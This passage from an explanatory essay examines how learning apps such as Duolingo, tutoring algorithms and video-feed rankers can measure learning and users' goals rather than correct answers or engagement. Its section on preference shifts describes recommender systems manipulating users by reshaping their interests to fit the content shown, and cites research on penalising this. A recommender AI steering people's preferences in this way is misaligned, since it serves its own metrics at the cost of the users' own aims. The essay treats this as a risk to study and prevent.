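where $a$ is the ability and $d$ the difficulty. If the two are equal, Ana has a 50% chance. After each answer, the system adjusts both numbers, much as a chess federation adjusts two players' ratings after a game. The adjustment is proportional to the prediction error. If Ana had a 93% chance of a correct answer, a mistake would change the numbers about 13 times as much as a success, because 0.93 is about 13 times 0.07.

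The second version replaced the first in May 2022. It describes a learner by 40 numbers instead of one, so it can represent someone who is good at the past tense but struggles with the future. It also uses answers from unfinished lessons, which the first version never received. People abandon roughly a fifth of the lessons they start. The builders suspect that many people quit when they reached something hard, in which case the missing answers probably contained a higher share of mistakes than the rest.

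The predicted probability of a correct answer, whether high or low, isn't enough to tell what the learner has understood. Luis von Ahn, a founder of Duolingo, acknowledged this in VentureBeat's *How Duolingo uses AI in every part of its app*, which is also the source of the 93% figure. The system can predict that someone will translate a sentence correctly without identifying which words or rules they know.

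In *Duolingo's Klinton Bicknell on AI creating high quality learning experiences*, Bicknell told INDIAai that Duolingo uses the predictions to choose moderately difficult exercises, which it expects to be better for learning and less discouraging. This makes the raw share of correct answers a poor measure of progress. If the exercises get harder as Ana improves, she could get 85% right in both March and June even though her Spanish is much better by June. Her score would also rise without any improvement in her Spanish if Duolingo made the exercises easier.

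IEEE Spectrum reports that Birdbrain raised both engagement and learning in controlled tests, and that the second version raised them further. Engagement here means time spent on tasks in the app, and learning means how quickly people advanced to harder material. The article doesn't give the size of either effect.

Moving through a course faster is better evidence of learning than coming back to it, but Birdbrain also helped choose the exercises people had to complete. If it chose slightly easier ones, people could advance faster without knowing more. Giving both groups the same separate test would have shown whether the faster group had learned more.

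### Rewarding progress instead of correct answers

If a program earned a reward for every correct answer, it could do well by giving Ana exercises she had already mastered. Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reward improvement instead. Their algorithm, ZPDES, looks at a learner's last $d$ answers to one type of exercise and calculates

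$$r=(\text{success rate in the later half})-(\text{success rate in the earlier half}).$$

Suppose that, of Ana's last eight answers to exercises on ordering food, one of the first four was right and three of the next four were. The reward for that type of exercise is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The reward is zero for exercises she always gets right or always gets wrong. The algorithm then gives her more of the types that have recently had high rewards, and occasionally tries others in case they have become useful. A teacher limits its choices by specifying which types must come before others.

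The reward is noisy. A learner who learns nothing and gets half the answers right by luck would still score 0.5 or more about one time in seven. *Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) describes a later version that compares each answer with a running average of earlier ones, which somewhat reduces the effect of luck. This version can also withdraw exercises that a learner gets right too often.

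Clement and colleagues tested ZPDES with about 400 children aged seven and eight at 11 schools around Bordeaux. The children practised paying for things and giving change. The researchers divided each class into four groups. One group didn't use the software, one followed a sequence of exercises designed by an expert, one got exercises chosen by ZPDES, and one got exercises chosen by a second algorithm that also estimated each child's skills. The three groups with the software used it for 40 minutes.

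On the hardest exercises, which involved giving change for two objects, children using ZPDES reached an average difficulty level of 1.05, compared with 0.14 for those following the expert's sequence. On the easiest type, buying a single object, children following the expert's sequence reached the higher level, 5.42 compared with 2.79. These levels partly depend on which exercises each method assigned, so they can't show which method taught the children more.

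The researchers also tested the children a few days before and a few days after the session. About 65% of the software users who started at level 1 for buying one object moved up at least one level. In the group without the software, only 15% of the children who started at the two lowest levels moved up. This is good evidence that 40 minutes of practice helped, but it doesn't show that ZPDES chose better exercises than the expert, because the comparison was between children who used the software and children who didn't. The test also left out giving change for two objects, where ZPDES had done so well, because it wasn't in the official curriculum for that age.

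Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which sequence of choices earns the most reward. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, Bassen and colleagues based the program's reward on the change in a learner's test scores from before a course to after it. This comes much closer to measuring learning than counting correct practice answers does, but the program receives its reward only when the course ends.

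The same paper cites a review by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, who found that these programs can work well when designers build theories of human learning into them. The review covers 41 experiments with real learners. In 21 of them, a schedule found by reinforcement learning beat all the alternatives, usually on a later test or on the time people took to master the material. In another ten, there was no significant difference.

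The results depended heavily on what people were learning. Reinforcement learning performed best in 11 of 14 experiments on tasks like memorizing vocabulary, where each word can count as a separate item and psychologists have good models of how people forget. When later material built on earlier material, reinforcement learning did not clearly outperform every alternative in any experiment. Learning to hold a conversation resembles this second kind of task more than Ana's vocabulary practice does.

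### Good practice, little learning

The psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguish performance, which is what people can do during practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts. If Ana crams ten words on Monday evening by translating them over and over, she will soon get them all right, but she may have forgotten most of them by the weekend.

Settles and Meeder describe experiments that Hermann Ebbinghaus ran on his own memory and published in 1885. After a day of cramming, he could accurately recite sequences of 12 nonsense syllables. He got comparable results with half as many repetitions when he spread them over three days. An app that chose exercises to maximize the same day's correct answers would tend to favour cramming.

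Mistakes can be a good sign. *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* (2026) uses data from a trial of language-tutoring software in German secondary schools to predict pupils' scores on an English test from how they had studied. Among pupils who started with little knowledge but moderate motivation, those who got frequent feedback and corrected their mistakes tended to do better. In other groups, similar study behaviour was related to scores differently. These are only correlations, because the trial randomly assigned classes or schools, not how pupils studied. Still, they are a reason not to treat every wrong answer as a failure by the app.

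Learners can also get answers right without working them out, which Ryan Baker and colleagues call gaming the system. A pupil might click through the hints until the program reveals the solution, or try every option in turn. Ana wants to speak the language, so she has little reason to cheat, but she might do it just before midnight to keep up a streak of daily lessons. One reader commented below the IEEE Spectrum article that he still did five minutes of Duolingo a day to keep his streak, after more than 2,000 days, although he thought many people couldn't learn much from the app alone. The app's records would make him look like a model pupil, though he is only one example.

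Chatbots make it easy to get correct answers without learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) gives experimental evidence of this from nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty ordinary classes in grades 9 to 11, which had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023.

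The researchers randomly assigned pupils to practice in one of three ways. One group worked without AI, and another used "GPT Base", which was much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used "GPT Tutor", which gave hints but didn't give away the answer, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* explains. All three groups then took a test without AI.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice with AI | Test without AI |
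|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

GPT Base harmed pupils' learning, and the tutor's large advantage during practice disappeared in the test, but practice results alone would have made both tools look successful. Asking the pupils wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The experiment covered only four sessions, so the effects over a whole school year could be larger or smaller.

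A study of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggests that the same thing is happening outside experiments. Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at McGraw Hill released it in June 2026. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT's release, students solved more word problems correctly in unsupervised practice but fewer in supervised placement tests. By late 2025, high school students were also spending 31% less time on each word problem. Their results on graphing problems didn't decline, so a general fall in mathematical ability is an unlikely explanation.

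The size of the effect is less clear because FutureEd gives two figures that don't match. It reports that correct answers to word problems in supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60%, but also that the odds of a correct answer fell by roughly 25%. A 25% fall would take the odds from 4:1 to 3:1, which is 75% correct, not 60%. The researchers also couldn't see whether students were using AI, and the study hasn't yet been peer-reviewed. Even so, results improved in practice and got worse in supervised tests, so a platform that recorded only practice would have reported an improvement.

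AI help doesn't always have this effect. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants, in which people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for people who had no help. The harm in Turkey therefore probably came from how pupils used the chatbot, not from the help being written by an AI. An app can find out whether its help improves or harms learning only by testing people after the help is removed.

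### From a correct answer to a conversation

Portnoff and colleagues, who all work at Duolingo, agree that practice answers are not enough to show whether a learner is reaching the goal. They point out that learners choose what to study and how often to revisit it. Two people with the same share of correct answers may therefore have practised quite different material. Duolingo added two kinds of test to address this.

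Duolingo gives learners in some courses a Checkpoint Quiz at the end of each unit. It has seven questions on the unit just finished, seven on the next unit, and a short writing task. At the following checkpoint, learners answer the questions on that next unit again, so Duolingo can compare their answers before and after they studied it. These questions don't appear in the lessons, and the app doesn't correct the answers, so people can't do well by memorizing them.

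The other test, the Review Exercise, is a question from three or five skills earlier that the app adds to a current lesson. It measures whether people still remember earlier material after moving on. It is available in every course, but its questions come from the lessons, so a learner may just recognise a sentence she has seen before.

Duolingo's courses at the time let people repeat each lesson at harder levels. People who completed more levels got better quiz results, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. To reduce this problem, Portnoff and colleagues used the Review Exercises to compare people who had repeated a particular lesson with people who had repeated the lesson just before it but not yet that one. Both groups had chosen to repeat material, but those who had repeated the lesson itself were more likely to answer the later question correctly, at least after the first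 repetition. This is fairly good evidence that repetition helped, although the people who repeated the lesson had also seen it more recently, which may explain some of the difference.

Duolingo then changed its app to encourage people to do the harder levels. In A/B tests, the changes increased the number of lessons people completed at each optional level by more than 10%. The number of completed lessons is another measure of engagement, so the case for expecting more learning depends on the earlier comparison. Portnoff and colleagues suggest that future A/B tests could use Review Exercises to measure learning directly, which would be clearly better than counting lessons.

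To get from correct answers to a conversation in June, Ana has to pass through several stages, and each needs different evidence:

| What Ana can do | Evidence it would need | Closest measure described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly tonight | Answers adjusted for guessing and difficulty | Knowledge tracing, Birdbrain |
| Remember it a month later | An answer without help after a fixed delay | Review Exercises, though the delay varies |
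| Use it in a new sentence | Questions that don't appear in her lessons | Checkpoint Quiz |
| Hold a conversation | An unscripted talk with a stranger | None |

The Checkpoint Quiz tests vocabulary, grammar, listening, reading and writing, but not speaking. Ana's trouble is that she freezes when anyone answers her. No one answers her in a quiz, so she could pass every checkpoint in the course and still freeze in conversation.

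Even excellent recall may not be enough. Suppose an exchange at the station needs ten words, and Ana has a 90% chance of recalling each one in time. If the chances are independent, she will recall all ten only 35% of the time. A good speaker can work around a missing word, but the app would have to teach and test that skill separately.

The one result for Duolingo as a whole comes from a 2012 report from Queens College in New York, in which Vesselinov and Grego estimated that 34 hours on the app were equivalent to a full semester of university Spanish. Settles and Meeder cite the estimate as early research. Unlike the company's retention experiments, it concerns what people learned, but plenty of people finish a semester of Spanish unable to hold a conversation. The report also predates half-life regression and Birdbrain, so it can't show whether either of them improved the app. The published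 evidence on those two systems comes from people who built them.

A better experiment would randomly assign beginners to two versions of an app and have a stranger telephone each of them in Spanish some months later. Raters who didn't know which version each person had used would judge recordings of the calls. The researchers would also have to call the people who had quit. If one version were so hard that the weaker learners left, those who remained would sound better even if it had taught them nothing extra.

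Calling millions of learners would be impractical, but calling a sample would be enough to check the tests that are easier to run. If the people who did well on delayed questions in April also coped with the call in June, Duolingo could use those questions as an early sign of progress towards holding a conversation. If they didn't, it would need a test in which someone replies to the learner.

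## How can anyone measure whether a ranking serves users' goals?

A video feed can't directly test whether its users are learning Spanish, so platforms that want better evidence than clicks usually use item-level surveys, which ask users a short question about an item they have just seen. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues were using them. The answers improve rankings, but they are opinions about single videos and don't show whether Ana will be able to hold a conversation in Spanish in June. To find out whether a ranking helps with that, somebody has to run a longer experiment and measure the result outside the feed.

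### From a few answers to everyone's feed

A model can learn from a few users' answers to predict everyone else's, and the platform then adds the predictions to the ranking score. This works only if the answers are reasonably representative, so the app shows a question after randomly chosen views. A few heavy users produce most likes and button presses, and random sampling keeps them from dominating the survey too. Some groups also answer more often than others, so analysts give extra weight to answers from groups that rarely respond.

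Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses viewer surveys to help rank Facebook's short videos. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce each answer to yes or no and train a small model to predict it. The model's main inputs are predictions that the ranking system already makes, such as the chance of a like. Facebook uses the new prediction in both retrieval and the final ranking score.

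Before this, Facebook had guessed people's interests by a fixed rule. The new model did better against the survey answers:

| | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos it called a match that users agreed were one | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that users considered about 39% of the videos a match. A program that always answered "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the old rule. The new model is a real improvement, but more than a third of the videos it picks still don't match.

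In Meta's A/B test of the system with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta's account doesn't include the length of the test or the margins of error. The change in ratings shows that the system does what its designers trained it to do, and the rise in engagement suggests that Facebook didn't have to give up engagement to improve ratings.

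### Asking people whether they will come back

The wording of a survey question matters a good deal. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large video platform: Facebook's question about interests, "Was this video worth your time?", and their own, which asked how likely the person was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each, in 18 countries. The questions could appear after any video, including one the person had skipped, because otherwise the platform would learn only about videos that people chose to watch.

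The Meta researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day. They started with data the platform already had, such as the person's activity over the past 28 days, and added the answer to one question at a time.

| Answer added to the prediction | Correct for all users | Correct for users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% | 76.0% |
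| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference, as its designers had hoped. The third row shows that once the model had data on a person's habits, adding her report that a video had been worth her time didn't improve its prediction of whether she would come back. One video among hundreds may matter too little, or people may return for reasons that have little to do with whether their time was well spent. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives.

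Answers to the winning question may also reflect the person more than the video. Somebody who opens the app every night can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost anything, so her answer would predict her return well even if the video had no effect on it.

An experiment can separate the two. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers and used its estimates to adjust the ranking. A video got a fixed bonus if the estimated chance of a "likely" answer was above 0.76. Below 0.38, it got a penalty that grew with the shortfall. In between, its score stayed the same.

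Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or roughly one extra session in 3,300. (The paper labels its changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a number of sessions.) The effects on unwanted content were clearer, with reported content falling by 1.36% and presses of "not interested" by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues presented the measure in their October 2025 preprint as a way to capture long-term satisfaction, but they acknowledge in the published paper that two weeks can't establish lasting value for users.

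Ana could answer all these questions honestly without revealing her goal. She might say that a comedy clip matches her interests a great deal and that she will very likely return for more. She might then say that a pronunciation drill matches them moderately and that she doubts she will return for another. A ranking built on these answers would promote the clip and might penalise the drill.

A platform could instead ask, "Did this help with something you are trying to do?" That is a better question, and I know of no good reason not to try it, but Ana would often have to guess the answer and might guess wrong. The Turkish pupils who practised with AI, for example, thought they had learned more than they had.

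### What platforms have learned from their own surveys

Even good survey models predict individual answers poorly. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still improve a ranking across billions of views, but they are little help in judging whether a particular video was right for Ana.

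People also tend to give high ratings. Participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" was an easy standard to meet. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies can also word survey questions to suit themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms trying out different questions to find ones whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. Users who answered that question hadn't necessarily asked for less misinformation, though reducing it may be a good idea.

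Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others didn't. According to the paper, there was no known clear public evidence in 2024 that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Meta's two experiments now provide some evidence that it does, at least over short periods.

Changing a ranking often changes how many people say in surveys that they have seen nudity or bullying, but it seldom changes satisfaction with the platform enough for an experiment to detect. Effects on well-being or political polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking in 2018, it found no difference in general well-being. An Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect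 on well-being.

Rankings could still affect people's lives despite these results. Most of the experiments changed one part of a feed for a few months, and they couldn't capture how publishers respond to a ranking. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", which is encouraging for measuring goals, because whether Ana can hold a conversation is a much narrower question than whether her life is going well.

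### How many answers an experiment needs

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with their feed, and a better ranking would raise this to 60.5%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed in each of two groups:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of satisfied users and $d$ is the difference to detect. The result is 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.005², or about 154,000 answers per group. If 2% of people respond, the platform has to send about 7.7 million invitations per group. The 2% is an assumption, but it is close to the 3% response rate of the Videoland survey described earlier.

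The 16 comes from the convention of accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Meeting both conditions requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The square of that standard error is $2p(1-p)/n$, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

Because $d$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many answers. This favours the largest platforms, and a result of "no significant effect" in a small test may only mean that the test was too small.

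An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Imagine that a new ranking raises satisfaction by 5 points among the tenth of users who are trying to learn something and does nothing for anyone else. The average rise is half a point, so a survey of everyone needs 154,000 answers per experiment group to detect it. A survey of the learners alone needs about 1,500, if 60% of them were satisfied initially. But the platform has to know who the learners are before the experiment starts. If analysts look for them afterwards, they can keep trying different subsets of users until one appears, by chance, to have benefited.

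### People who don't answer

A large sample doesn't correct for some groups of users answering less often than others. Say that light users make up half of a platform's users but give only a fifth of the answers. If 70% of the heavy users' answers and 50% of the light users' answers are favourable, 66% of all answers are favourable. Counting each light user's answer four times as much as a heavy user's lowers the estimate to 60%.

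Bakhshi and colleagues weighted answers by age, region, activity and time on the platform. But weighting assumes that, within each group, people who answer are like those who don't. If satisfied light users are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, half of light users' answers will be favourable when only a third of light users are satisfied. Weighting by age or activity can't correct this.

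The best remedy is to take a random sample of the people who ignored the question and try much harder to get their answers, by emailing them or offering payment. An A/B test also helps, because a bias that is the same in both groups largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel if one ranking drives unhappy people away. Those people will never see a question inside the app, so researchers need a way to contact them after they leave.

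### Results that come late, from many videos

A ranking change can have opposite effects in the short and long term. When YouTube ranked videos it considered "trashy" or sensational lower, people were spending 0.5% less time watching after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group that had kept the old ranking. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users viewed about 0.4% more items after a month, but were less active than other users after two years.

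The most reliable remedy is a long-term holdout, in which a random group of users keeps the old version for a year or more. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter. Long holdouts tie up users that a small platform needs for testing other features.

Platforms can't wait a year before every decision, so they also look for surrogates, early measures that predict a later outcome. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proposes them because the link between one recommendation and a much later visit is so weak. A correlation across users isn't enough to justify a surrogate. Users who save many Spanish videos in February may speak better in June because they were keener from the start. A better test is whether past ranking changes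 that increased saving also improved people's Spanish.

Dividing the credit among videos is harder still. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a partial solution used at Pinterest. When people return to an item they saved earlier, the system credits the original save, and the ranking learns to favour items that people are likely to revisit. The method raised the number of active users by 0.1%. It works because Pinterest records which item each person came back to.

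Ana's conversation in June will leave no such record. If she has watched 600 videos by then, no one will be able to tell from her history how much each one contributed. Researchers can instead randomise whole rankings or one part of them. They might show half of the learners dialogues with pauses for a reply and the other half dialogues without pauses, then compare how the two groups speak. The results would show which kind of dialogue the recommender should favour, though not which video helped Ana most.

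### When the user changes

In April, Ana might take a job that requires her to write Spanish, or decide she would rather learn Italian. A feed that kept preparing her for conversation could then succeed by the original measure and be of no use to her. The platform should ask about her goal every month or so and adjust the feed if it changes. An experimenter should also keep a record of her original goal and include her in the results, because the ranking may have led her to change her mind.

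Surveys can mislead when a feed changes its users' interests. Suppose a feed showed Ana so much comedy that she stopped caring about Spanish. Her ratings of how well videos matched her interests would go up, because the feed would have changed her interests to fit the videos.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to guard against this. The method trains a model on past interactions to predict how a new ranking would shift people's preferences, then penalises rankings whose predicted shifts differ too much from those expected under a ranking that people consider safe. In simulations, this prevented manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. But somebody has to decide which ranking is safe, and people often welcome a change in their tastes, as Ana might if she discovered that she loves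 talking to strangers.

Researchers can best protect their measurements from a ranking's influence by recording what people want before it can affect them, then asking later whether they are glad of any change. The later answer isn't enough on its own because the feed helped shape the person giving it, but the earlier answer came from someone who hadn't yet tried the alternatives. When the two answers differ, researchers should report both.

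### When the measure stops working

Any of these measures can become less reliable once a platform ranks by it. If videos rank higher when viewers say they plan to come back, a Spanish teacher has a reason to split one lesson into eight and end each part just before the answer. Viewers would truthfully say they plan to come back, but the lessons would be worse.

Choosing among experiments causes a similar problem even if nobody changes their behaviour. If a platform tests 20 changes that have no effect, the one with the best result will appear to help by nearly two standard errors on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a simple correction, which is to choose the winner using one part of the data and measure its effect using another.

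A platform can check whether its proxies still reflect users' goals by measuring one outcome that it doesn't use for ranking. For example, it might rank by survey predictions and saved dialogues, but phone a random sample of learners twice a year. If the predictions kept rising while the learners reported no improvement over the phone, the proxy would have failed. If engineers began tuning the ranking to improve the phone results, they would need another check.

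### Experiments without the platform's help

Outsiders can now run some of these experiments. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes one in which participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. The extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model identified those expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The server then returned the posts in a new order, which took about three seconds when someone first opened the feed.

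The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed. Then some participants saw fewer hostile posts and others saw more, while control groups kept the order X had chosen. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did.

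The researchers measured feelings both in the feed and in a later survey. In the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, but the later survey showed no significant effect on emotions. Asking at both times would let a platform detect the benefit without overestimating how long it lasts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, three of which came from a competition. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of political polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. People given the alternatives spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so the researchers conclude that a ranking can be better for society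 without necessarily reducing engagement. These people also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations).

By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.027 with a single survey would take about 22,000 people per group. Surveying the same people before and after the change and comparing how much their answers shifted would take only a fifth as many, if the two answers have a correlation of 0.9. The effect on polarization still needs replication, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and this one only just reached significance. The similar result from Piccardi's experiment makes it more credible.

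One of the five rankings aimed to improve people's knowledge of the news by adding articles from 95 credible news outlets until they made up as much as 15% of a person's feed. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but had no significant effect on news knowledge. Ana's feed could fail in the same way by showing her plenty of Spanish that she never learns to use.

A research group can afford these experiments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries, estimated the cost of recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranking at about $50,000. But the extension works only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media on their phones. The experiments also can't show how creators would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking.

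Researchers can avoid some of these limits by running their own recommender. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, which sends people a newsletter of personalised news and a short weekly survey. Its users stay longer than participants in a typical laboratory study, so researchers can follow them over time. But the results may not apply to feeds where news competes with an endless supply of comedy clips.

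### A trial that measures goals

None of these experiments began by asking participants what they were trying to achieve. A trial that did so could use the same tools:

1. Each participant names a goal, a date and a test that somebody else can judge. Ana chooses a ten-minute telephone call in Spanish, and someone who wants to run chooses a timed five kilometres. Everyone takes the test once at the start.
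2. All participants write their goal in the same text box, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to one of three rankings. The first ignores what they wrote. The second promotes videos on the topic. The third promotes videos that it expects to help, using evidence such as delayed quizzes.
3. Every few weeks, the researchers ask participants in the morning whether they were glad of how they had spent the previous evening, and whether the goal still stands.
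4. On the chosen date, assessors who don't know which ranking each person had give the test again. They contact everyone, including people who stopped using the feed.

The study includes a text box that does nothing because people like having a control whether or not it works, and because writing down a goal may itself help. The researchers should tell participants in advance that some of the boxes will have no effect. Comparing the second and third rankings would show whether helping people takes more than giving them the right topic.

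Suppose 20% of people reach their goal with the first ranking, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 30% with a different one. They need results from about 300 people per group, or 900 across three groups, which is fewer than completed Piccardi's experiment. To detect a rise of 2 points, they need about 6,600 per group. The smaller rise may well be more realistic, because a feed is a small part of how anyone learns a language or trains for a race.

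Keeping people in the trial would probably be the hardest part. Stray and colleagues got 16,823 answers to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. If a similar share took the final test, the trial would have to start with more than four times as many people as it needed at the end. People who had given up on their goals might also be the least willing to answer the phone. Paying everyone who takes the final test, whatever their result, would be worth the cost.

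The researchers should report goals, satisfaction and time in the app separately, because a single score would hide the trade-offs between them that Ana would most want to decide for herself. She might reach her goal because the third ranking sent her off to practise with a neighbour, which a platform would record as a loss of viewing time. She might also pass the test but say that the feed had ruined her evenings.
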